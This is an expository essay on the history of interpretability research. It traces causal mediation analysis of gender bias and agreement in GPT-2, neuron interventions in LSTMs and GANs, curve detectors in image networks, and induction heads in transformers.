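Later papers connect BERT's attention to separator tokens with attention sinks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites Clark and colleagues alongside recent studies for the no-op interpretation, and repeats Barbero and colleagues' finding that almost 80 per cent of attention in the largest Llama 3 model goes to the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reproduces Clark and colleagues' graph of attention to separators to illustrate sinks in BERT. These citations show that researchers now regard the two as the same phenomenon.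 They don't show that the BERT finding led to the term "attention sink", because the term was already in use when these papers appeared.

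## How does causal mediation analysis find the parts of a model that matter?

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on a model's output passes through one component, such as a neuron or an attention head. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the component's value from one run into the other, and records how much the output changes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to the study of language models. The method ties a specific change in the input to a specific component, whereas pruning a head doesn't show what information the head carried, and amnesic probing removes a property from a whole layer at a time.

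### Interventions before 2020

NLP researchers began by changing the internal states of recurrent networks. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the network's state at each word. In sentences where the network later chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject noun, before any misleading noun had appeared.

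They therefore tried to correct the state at that point. They paused the network after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the right answer, and moved the state a short way in the direction that reduced the probe's error *L*:

*h′* = *h* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*h*

The step size *η* was 0.5. For a linear probe with cross-entropy loss, the gradient is (*p* − *z*)*w*, where *p* is the predicted probability of a plural and *z* is 1 if the subject is plural. The small probe from earlier has *w* = (2, −0.5). For a plural subject at (0.2, 1), it gives "plural" a probability of 0.48. One step moves the state to (0.72, 0.87) and raises the probability to 0.73.

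The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent for ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent for nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Its other predictions hardly changed. Giulianelli and colleagues had to supply the right answer, so the method could not repair a model in use. But the improvement is good evidence that the network used the information the probe had found.

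Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for individual units that encoded grammatical number in the same network. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested it on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy". Removing either of two units brought accuracy close to chance (50 per cent) on some sentences. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb fell from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent. Without unit 776, accuracy on the reverse combination fell from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent. Neither unit mattered much when the verb came straight after the subject, because other units also tracked the number of the most recent noun.

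Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the network protected the number it had stored. Unit 1150 stayed active from the subject to the verb, and its unusually large weights to both number units kept new nouns from overwriting what those units stored. The paper describes its aim as a "mechanistic understanding" and the connected units as a "circuit", a year before the first Distill article on circuits, though its stated inspiration was neuroscience.

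Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, moved from deleting neurons to setting them to chosen values. They ranked each neuron by how closely it matched a neuron in separately trained translation systems, an idea from research on image networks. In an English–Spanish system, zeroing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. By adjusting a single neuron, they could change a verb from past to present tense 67 per cent of the time. For example, the verb in the translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" changed from *apoyó* ("supported") to *apoya* ("supports"). Even by adjusting five neurons, they could change number only 37 per cent of the time and gender only 21 per cent, perhaps because more neurons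 share that information.

David Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, carried out similar experiments on networks that generate images. A layer's activations determine the finished picture, so they must contain information about any tree in it. The researchers wanted to know which units cause the tree to appear. They forced a set of units *U* either on, at a fixed value, or off, at zero, and measured the average causal effect on an object *c*:

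*δ* = E[amount of *c* with *U* on] − E[amount of *c* with *U* off]

E is the average over many images and positions. In a network that generated conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 removed curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. Switching on "door" units added doors to buildings but never to the sky, so later layers could override the change. The researchers also switched off 20 units that produced visible flaws, which improved a standard measure of image quality from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better). Switching off 20 random units gave 43.17.

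Vision research may have influenced the work on language models indirectly. Vig and colleagues' paper cites neither *GAN Dissection* nor Anthony Bau's study. But Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both Bau's study and Vig's, and in the earlier study Bau and colleagues compare their deletions to similar experiments on image networks. They also open their discussion of control with a translation system's tendency to turn genderless Turkish sentences into the gender stereotypes "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". Vig and colleagues chose much the same example two years later.

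Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it doesn't normally take. Zeroing also removes all of the unit's effects, including those unrelated to the behaviour under study. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value greatly affects which components seem important. Mediation analysis takes this value from running the same model on a slightly different input.

### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

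The theory comes from research on cause and effect in medicine. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) traces it to James Robins and Sander Greenland, who defined "pure" direct and indirect effects in 1992, and to Judea Pearl, who renamed them "natural". Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the example of a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. So the drug can act on the disease directly or through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

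Let *Y*(*x*, *z*) be the patient's outcome with treatment *x* (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug) and aspirin intake *z*. Let *Z*(1) be the aspirin the patient would take with the drug, and *Z*(0) the amount without it. Then

total effect = *Y*(1, *Z*(1)) − *Y*(0, *Z*(0))
natural direct effect = *Y*(1, *Z*(0)) − *Y*(0, *Z*(0))
natural indirect effect = *Y*(0, *Z*(1)) − *Y*(0, *Z*(0))

To measure the natural direct effect, we give the patient the drug but keep their aspirin at the amount they would have chosen without the drug. To measure the natural indirect effect, we withhold the drug but give the patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. A manufacturer hoping to remove the headaches would want to know the direct effect, because it measures how well the drug would work without the extra aspirin.

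Pearl also defined a "controlled" direct effect, which is measured with everyone taking the same dose of aspirin. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding the aspirin dose constant blocks the indirect route, and the direct route has no variable to hold constant instead.

Doctors can rarely measure natural effects on an individual, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. They can only estimate averages, under assumptions that are often hard to check. Researchers who study a neural network can measure these effects on an individual sentence, because they can run it as often as they like, record every activation, and combine values from different runs.

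### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to gender stereotypes in GPT-2. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", a model may think "she" a likelier next word than "he". They measured this with the ratio

*y*(*u*) = *p*(anti-stereotypical word | *u*) / *p*(stereotypical word | *u*)

where *u* is the prompt. For the nurse, this is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". A value below 1 follows the stereotype, and an unbiased model would score 1.

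They then replaced the profession with a word that settles the gender the other way, such as "man" for "nurse" or "woman" for "doctor". They called this operation set-gender, and the unchanged prompt null. The component under study is the mediator *z*. For all three effects, they divided the result by the original ratio and averaged over prompts:

TE = E[ *y*(set-gender) / *y*(null) − 1 ]
NDE = E[ *y*(set-gender, *z* from null) / *y*(null) − 1 ]
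NIE = E[ *y*(null, *z* from set-gender) / *y*(null) − 1 ]

These are the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects. For the nurse prompt, each one compares a different run with the original.

| Run | Word in the prompt | Value of the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "nurse" | as for "nurse" |
| Total effect | "man" | as for "man" |
| Direct effect | "man" | held at its value for "nurse" |
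| Indirect effect | "nurse" | set to its value for "man" |

In the original run, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so *y* was about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, so *y* was about 13.1. The total effect is therefore 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To find a neuron's indirect effect, we run "The man said that" and save the neuron's value at "man". We then run "The nurse said that", replace the same neuron's value at "nurse" with the saved one, and let the model finish the run. Suppose *y* rises from 0.14 to 0.20. The indirect effect is 0.20 / 0.14 − 1, or about 0.43, a small part of the total effect of 92.6. The other neurons at "nurse" keep their original values, except those in later layers that this change affects.

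A high total effect can reflect a strong stereotype, a correct association between "man" and "he", or both. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have an original ratio of 1, but it should still give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "man". If its second ratio were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1.

### Prompts, models and controls

The 2,873 profession prompts combined 17 templates, such as "The ___ was fired because", with 169 professions. Vig and colleagues first checked that gender affected the model's pronoun predictions in every template. With "woman" in the gap, "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he", depending on the template.

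The prompts for studying attention heads were adapted from Winobias and Winogender, two collections that test how software interprets pronouns. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model should prefer the continuation "was caring" if it takes "she" to mean the nurse, and "was screaming" if it takes "she" to mean the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediators were the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words.

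The table shows total effects for five sizes of GPT-2 and for a version with random weights.

| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| Large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
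| XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The random model's near-zero effect on the profession prompts shows that the large effects come from training. On the pronoun sentences, the smallest trained models had effects not much larger than the random model's. Larger models mostly had larger effects on these sentences, but size made little consistent difference on the profession prompts.

Before computing these figures, Vig and colleagues dropped pronoun sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive one. This left 87 of the 160 Winobias sentences for GPT-2 small. Without this filter, the model's total effect was 0.12 instead of 0.25. The filtered figures therefore describe sentences on which the model already responded in the expected direction.

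### Ten heads out of 144

The researchers next measured each head's indirect effect in GPT-2 small. A few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest. To find out how many heads it took to match the effect of changing all 144, they added heads to a set one at a time, always choosing the one that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads were enough, and the first six they added came from layers 4 and 5.

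Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect when the researchers changed them, so ten heads that increased it could match the full set. The result still shows that a small group of heads was enough to produce the behaviour, and the random model had no such group.

The strongest heads were also fairly easy to interpret. In one example, head 10 in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, another attended to the words just after that person, and a third attended to the other person. Vig had already linked the layer 5 head to pronouns by looking at its attention maps, much as BERTology researchers had found specialised heads. The intervention added evidence that this head affected the output.

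Changing 4 per cent of the neurons matched the effect of changing them all. Over half of that 4 per cent were in the starting word vectors or the first layer. This partly follows from the design, because the researchers changed neurons at the profession word, and replacing the whole starting vector of "nurse" with that of "man" amounts to giving the model the other sentence.

Vig and colleagues also concluded that neurons work together. In GPT-2 small, the separate indirect effects of all the neurons added up to 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. But because the effects are measured as ratios, neurons that act independently could produce a similar gap. If each of 456 neurons raises *y* by 1 per cent, their separate effects add up to 4.56. Changing them all together multiplies *y* by 1.01⁴⁵⁶, or about 93, which is a joint effect of about 92.

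For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11 per cent of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2. Vig and colleagues took this to mean that heads mostly work independently. The heads' effects are much smaller, so multiplying them instead of adding them makes less difference.

### Why direct and indirect effects need not add up

In a nonlinear system, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing and recovery counts as 1, the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0.

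- With the drug and the aspirin it leads to, the patient recovers, so the total effect is 1.
- With the drug but no aspirin, the patient stays ill, so the direct effect is 0.
- With aspirin but no drug, the patient stays ill, so the indirect effect is 0.

The whole effect comes from the combination, which neither partial measure captures. Pearl proved a different rule that always holds:

total effect (0 → 1) = direct effect (0 → 1) − indirect effect (1 → 0)

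The last term measures the effect of keeping a treated patient on the drug while reducing aspirin to its untreated level. The patient would fall ill again, which is an effect of −1, so the total is 0 − (−1) = 1, as it should be. In a linear system, the reverse effect is always equal and opposite to the forward one, so the ordinary sum also works.

A transformer is nonlinear, but Vig and colleagues found that the two effects of GPT-2's attention heads added up to roughly the total. Their paper proves that the sum is exact if changing the mediator shifts *y* by the same amount under both inputs:

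*y*(swap) − *y*(swap, *z* from null) = *y*(null, *z* from swap) − *y*(null)

Here "swap" means changing "she" to "he". For every head and every Winobias example, they divided both sides by *y*(null) and compared them. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, passed through the origin and accounted for 78 per cent of the variation.

They found this surprising. It is perhaps less surprising for single heads, because a smooth function is nearly linear over small changes, and most heads changed the output very little. But the sum also approximated the total effect when they changed all the heads together. In that case, for every version except the smallest, more of the total effect passed through the attention weights than by other routes, such as the pronoun's own word vector.

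### What the NeurIPS reviewers doubted

A shorter version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. Its reviewers praised the approach but had several doubts about it.

One reviewer objected that the paper did not state the assumptions behind mediation analysis, especially that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. The residual connections, which carry each token's vector past every component, might violate this assumption. This is a serious worry in medicine, but I think it matters much less here because the researchers set the mediator themselves and know every calculation that produces the output. Anything that travels along a residual connection without passing through the mediator counts towards the direct effect. The reviewer recommended acceptance after reading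 the reply.

The same reviewer asked how the method would handle a property with more than two values, such as a neuron that encodes one of 20 topics. Mediation analysis needs a pair of inputs, and each of the 190 possible pairs of topics might point to different components. The longer paper does include a third option for gender, with "person" as the replacement and "they" as the predicted word. The result is hard to interpret because "they" may also refer to several people.

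Others doubted that the findings would generalise. The prompts were short, and the researchers changed only nouns, although verbs such as "cried" and "drove" may also carry stereotypes. The longer version extends the experiments to other models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from left to right, again had a few influential heads. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed. These models fill in blanks, so there is no single obvious way to score a two-word continuation. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads or spread over many, depending on the scoring method.

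One reviewer was concerned about how much computation it would take to test every component. The hidden states after GPT-2 small's 12 layers contain 9,216 neurons per token, so testing each one on all 2,873 profession prompts would take over 26 million runs. Testing every pair of neurons would take more than 42 million runs for a single prompt. Vig and colleagues had to add neurons in batches of 96 when they searched for the most influential set.

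Another reviewer wondered how the findings could be used, and whether they could help build an unbiased model. The paper suggests using mediation analysis to decide where to intervene against bias, but doesn't test this.

### Back to subject–verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to grammatical agreement. They state that they follow Vig's approach, and Gehrmann, Belinkov and Shieber worked on both studies. Another author was Tal Linzen, whose 2016 experiments had made agreement a standard test of language models.

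They generated 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some, the verb came straight after its subject ("The athlete confuses"). In others, adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separated them ("The mother behind the cars approves"). The measure *y* was the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and the intervention switched the subject between singular and plural. Switching the subject also switches which form is correct, so the total effect for a prompt becomes

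TE = 1 / (*y*(singular) × *y*(plural)) − 1

If a model gives the correct verb form 50 times the probability of the incorrect one after a singular subject, and 60 times after a plural subject, the total effect is 50 × 60 − 1, or 2,999.

When the verb immediately followed the subject, GPT-2's total effects ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, compared with less than 250 for gender. With random weights, the effects were near zero. Adverbs between the subject and verb increased the effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming, while phrases containing another noun reduced it. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects. They may choose the right verb more often without preferring it by a wider margin.

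Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effects of neurons and selected the 5 per cent with the strongest effects in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, these effects kept growing towards the top of the network. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked at the word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 probably has two mechanisms for agreement, as Lakretz and colleagues had found in an LSTM.

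The architecture may explain much of this difference. In "The keys are", the column for "keys" also predicts the verb, so its final hidden state determines the answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the column for "cabinet" predicts the verb, so attention heads first have to copy the subject's number there. They can't read the final hidden state of "keys", because no layers remain after it. Vig and colleagues changed neurons in the column of the word they replaced. If Finlayson and colleagues likewise changed neurons in the subject's column, the effect in the longer sentence would have to fall to zero by the final layer, and the upper-middle peak would suggest roughly where the heads copy the number.

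XLNet showed a similar curve for every structure, with effects close to zero in the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues suspected this was because XLNet trains on many different word orders. But XLNet also predicts each word from a separate placeholder position, so attention may have to carry over the subject's grammatical number even when the subject comes right before the verb.

They also compared the most influential neurons across sentence structures. In layer 21 of the 24-layer GPT-2, structures with similar grammar shared more of these neurons, much as the researchers had predicted from linguistic features. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) extends the comparison to other types of agreement and reports that they rely on the same units.

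Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent results for attention heads, although a few heads had stood out in the gender experiments. This is probably because Vig and colleagues' method changes attention weights, which determine where a head reads from but not what it copies. Changing "she" to "he" can redirect a head from the nurse to the farmer, but changing "keys" to "key" may leave the head reading from the same word and copying a different grammatical number. An intervention on attention weights would not detect that change. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that causal studies still haven't explored in much detail whether different constructions share the same heads.

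## What did the circuits programme bring from vision?

The circuits programme brought from its work on image networks the aim of explaining a network's computation step by step, a vocabulary of features and circuits, and the practice of reading algorithms from a network's weights. The image networks it had studied had no attention heads, so its researchers had to develop their own treatment of attention, drawing in part on NLP studies of BERT.

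### Features in an image network

Vision researchers had their own tradition of looking inside networks. As Barez and colleagues recount, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published visualisations of the image classifier AlexNet in 2014, which showed edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours on individual neurons before opening the Distill series with *Zoom In* (2020), a closer study of another classifier, InceptionV1.

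One of their tools was feature visualisation, which produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. It typically starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels *x* in the direction that raises the neuron's activation *a*:

*x′* = *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*

If a neuron responds to curves, its visualisation shows curves, because the image contains only what raised the activation. Collecting the photographs that activate the neuron most is simpler but riskier, since photographs of dogs often contain grass too, and it may be unclear which of them the neuron responds to. Text has no easy equivalent of visualisation because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. Researchers who study neurons in language models have therefore relied heavily on collecting the text that activates a neuron most, the method behind the interpretability illusion in BERT.

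Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative:

- *Features* are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and often a single neuron.
- *Circuits* consist of features and the weights that connect them, and researchers can understand them in detail.
- *Universality* means that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

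They acknowledged that others had suggested versions of the claims about features and universality.

Their most thorough example was a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves of one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector's response faded as the next one's grew. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves and checked which later neurons used their output. Several of these tests came from visual neuroscience rather than machine learning. Olah and colleagues had weaker evidence for universality. They had found curve detectors in four well-known types of image network, but called this evidence anecdotal.

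Other neurons responded to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues called these polysemantic. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and its visualisation showed all three rather than some subtle quality they shared. A weight between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 connections between meanings, which makes circuits much harder to read.

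### Reading a curve detector from its weights

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Its curve detectors take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights connecting an earlier detector to a later one of the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid. The positive weights lie along a curve, and most of the others are close to zero or slightly negative.

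Suppose five weights along the curve are 1 and the remaining twenty are −0.2. If the earlier detector is active at all five points on the curve and nowhere else, the later one receives 5. If it is active at only two of them and at three points elsewhere, the later one receives 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. The later detector therefore responds more strongly when short pieces of curve join up in the right shape. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve, so they suppress the response.

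In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its neurons responded much like InceptionV1's to curves of many sizes and orientations. This is strong evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does nothing else, because its detectors also have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

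A car detector in a later layer revealed a problem for the method. The detector combines windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally clean car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Sparse autoencoders later became the main tool for separating such mixtures.

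### From image neurons to attention heads

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to do for transformers what the Distill series had done for InceptionV1. They started with models of at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and left out the MLPs, on which they had made little progress. Leaving out the MLPs was a drastic simplification, because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

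The residual stream let circuits researchers extend their method of reading weights from vision models to transformers. Every component reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so researchers can multiply one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix to get the "virtual weights" between them, even if they are many layers apart.

However, they could not simply examine the stream one number at a time, as Olah and colleagues had examined neurons. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's output unchanged, so nothing in the architecture makes the individual numbers more meaningful than other directions. This fits the BERT study in which random directions produced patterns as often as individual neurons did.

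Elhage and colleagues also rewrote the formula for an attention head. Let *Q*, *K* and *V* be the matrices that produce its queries, keys and values, and *O* the matrix that converts its result back to the width of the stream. Leaving out the scaling factor,

score(*i*, *j*) = *hᵢ*ᵀ (*Q*ᵀ*K*) *hⱼ*
outputᵢ = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ* (*OV*) *hⱼ*

The query-key (QK) matrix, *Q*ᵀ*K*, determines where an attention head reads from. The output-value (OV) matrix, *OV*, determines what the head copies and how that affects the residual stream. In their experiments on heads, Vig and colleagues had changed only where a head reads from.

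With the attention weights held fixed, and a rescaling step left out, a model without MLPs is linear. Its formula can then be multiplied out into a sum of separate paths from input to output, a step that Elhage and colleagues call path expansion. Let *tⱼ* stand for token *j*, *E* for the matrix that looks up its vector, and *U* for the final matrix that produces the scores. For a one-layer model,

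next-token scoresᵢ = *UE tᵢ* + Σₖ Σⱼ *αₖ,ᵢⱼ* *UOₖVₖE tⱼ*

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can represent only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms belongs to a head *k*, and the table *UOₖVₖE* shows how much attending to each token raises the score of every possible next token. A similar table, *E*ᵀ*Qₖ*ᵀ*KₖE*, gives the attention scores between tokens. Each entry is easy to interpret, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

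A head's QK and OV tables explain some of its odd mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever the head attends to "keep". The head must therefore also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights.

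To detect copying in their one-layer model, the researchers computed the eigenvalues of each head's OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, though the researchers warned that a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of some of the tokens it copies.

### Two heads and a repeated sequence

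With a second layer, heads can work together. The formula now expands like (1 + *b*)(1 + *a*) = 1 + *a* + *b* + *ba*, where the last term is a path through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the later head copies what the earlier head has already moved. A later head can also use an earlier head's output in its queries (Q-composition) or its keys (K-composition), which changes where it attends.

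The most important result in their small two-layer models was the induction head, which relies on K-composition. Suppose the input is a start marker followed by "fork lamp river fork". An earlier head attends to the previous token and copies it, so the hidden state for "lamp" also contains "fork". The induction head at the final "fork" compares that word with these copied tokens. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, softmax gives the following weights.

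| Token | Previous token, from the earlier head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | start marker | 0 | 0.01 |
| fork | start marker | 0 | 0.01 |
| **lamp** | **fork** | **5** | **0.97** |
| river | lamp | 0 | 0.01 |
| fork | river | 0 | 0.01 |

The induction head's OV matrix then copies "lamp" and raises its probability as the next token. A one-layer model can't do this, because the key for "lamp" would contain nothing about the word before it. When there is no match, an induction head attends mostly to the start marker and adds almost nothing, as the BERT heads did with separator tokens.

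Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on random tokens repeated three times, so the heads could not rely on knowing which words usually go together. The heads still attended where the explanation predicted. The weights also supported the explanation, since both the matrix that matches tokens and the one that copies them had mostly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. The researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but that alone would not have made the eigenvalues positive.

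The circuit turned out to be somewhat more complicated than first reported. Olah later found a bug in the code that measured composition. In the corrected figures, two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to several recent tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a similar result from his group's own two-layer models in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The group replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the model's predictions survived. The pattern preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, the simple rule preserved about 65 per cent, and allowing it to match two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter unexplained.

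### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed that induction heads account for most of a language model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Since they couldn't yet read circuits from the weights of models with MLPs, they identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. In this respect their study was closer to earlier NLP work on heads than to the work on curve detectors.

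In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The gap between the loss at position 50 and the lower loss at position 500 grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so the model gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the training curve. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

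To go beyond this correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

*kⱼ′* = *s kⱼ* + (1 − *s*) *kⱼ₋₁*

The model learns the value of *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", one layer is enough for an induction head, because the key for "lamp" can include "fork" without an earlier head. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

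They also removed heads one at a time from their small models. In the models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In the largest model, they found heads that met the definition but did more than literal copying. During translation, one attended to the next word to be translated in the original sentence. They tested another on lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "March snake: 0", where the number depended on whether the first word was a colour or a month and whether the second was a fruit or an animal. When the model predicted the number for a new line, this head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

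The case was much weaker for large models, as the researchers acknowledged. They had no ablations for these models and at most 15 snapshots of each one's training. Other kinds of cooperation between heads might also form at the same time and account for much of the in-context learning. The smeared keys are evidence against this in small models, because a one-layer model has no earlier heads to cooperate with, but they don't rule it out in larger ones.

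The measure gave a difference of about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, even though larger models are far better at learning tasks from examples. Larger models did predict every token better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure does not cover.

### What later studies revised

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) separated the two meanings of "in-context learning". They measured both few-shot accuracy (the share of correct answers after ten worked examples of a task) and the difference in loss in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

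Researchers have compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs seem to encode which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. The method for finding function-vector heads came from causal mediation analysis. A researcher records a head's average output over prompts with correct examples, inserts it into a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled, and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises.

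In the first experiment, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. But some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In models with over 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the difference in loss more than function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank with model size.

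So Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis holds up better for the quantity they measured than for learning from examples. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) gave induction heads a central role in few-shot learning too, but Yin and Steinhardt suspect that such results partly reflect heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads. They also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training, but never the reverse. Induction may therefore help a model learn the mechanism that replaces it, though this remains speculation.

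Induction heads seem important for recalling things in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing these heads weakened models' tendency to continue with whatever had followed a token's previous occurrence. Removing them also harmed recall of lists in order more than removing random heads did.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can do more than count exact matches. In the "fork lamp" example, lowering the score for a match from 5 to 1 reduces the weight on "lamp" from 0.97 to 0.40, and the rest goes to tokens that don't match. The paper relates this spreading to smoothing, which older language models used to avoid relying too heavily on rare sequences. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the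 time an induction head takes to form in a simplified model grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes formation take about four times as long. It is less clear when and why the heads form in training on natural language, which *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) investigates.

Attention heads, like neurons, can have several unrelated roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that this is true of at least 90 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads, so "induction head" may describe only one of the things a head does. Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 uses a different circuit for induction, based on positions, in which an earlier head locates the previous occurrence of the current token and the induction head attends one place further on.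 These findings fit a weak form of universality, in which models share behaviours, better than the strong form, in which they share circuits too.

### What the authors said they owed

Elhage and colleagues present their paper as the transformer counterpart of the Distill work, and Olah led both projects. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post about the transformer project, quotes its summary: "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try." They meant to try reverse engineering, which they compare to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the comparison to Olah's 2015 writing on neural networks and functional programming.

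The circuits programme took its vocabulary from vision as well as its aim. Neel Nanda's glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, lists both curve circuits, from vision models, and induction circuits, from language models, as examples of circuits. Feature visualisation has also lasted longer than its dependence on pixels might suggest. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for attention heads as conceptually similar to the displays researchers use for features, although the tool shows how heads behave on real text instead of generating an input.

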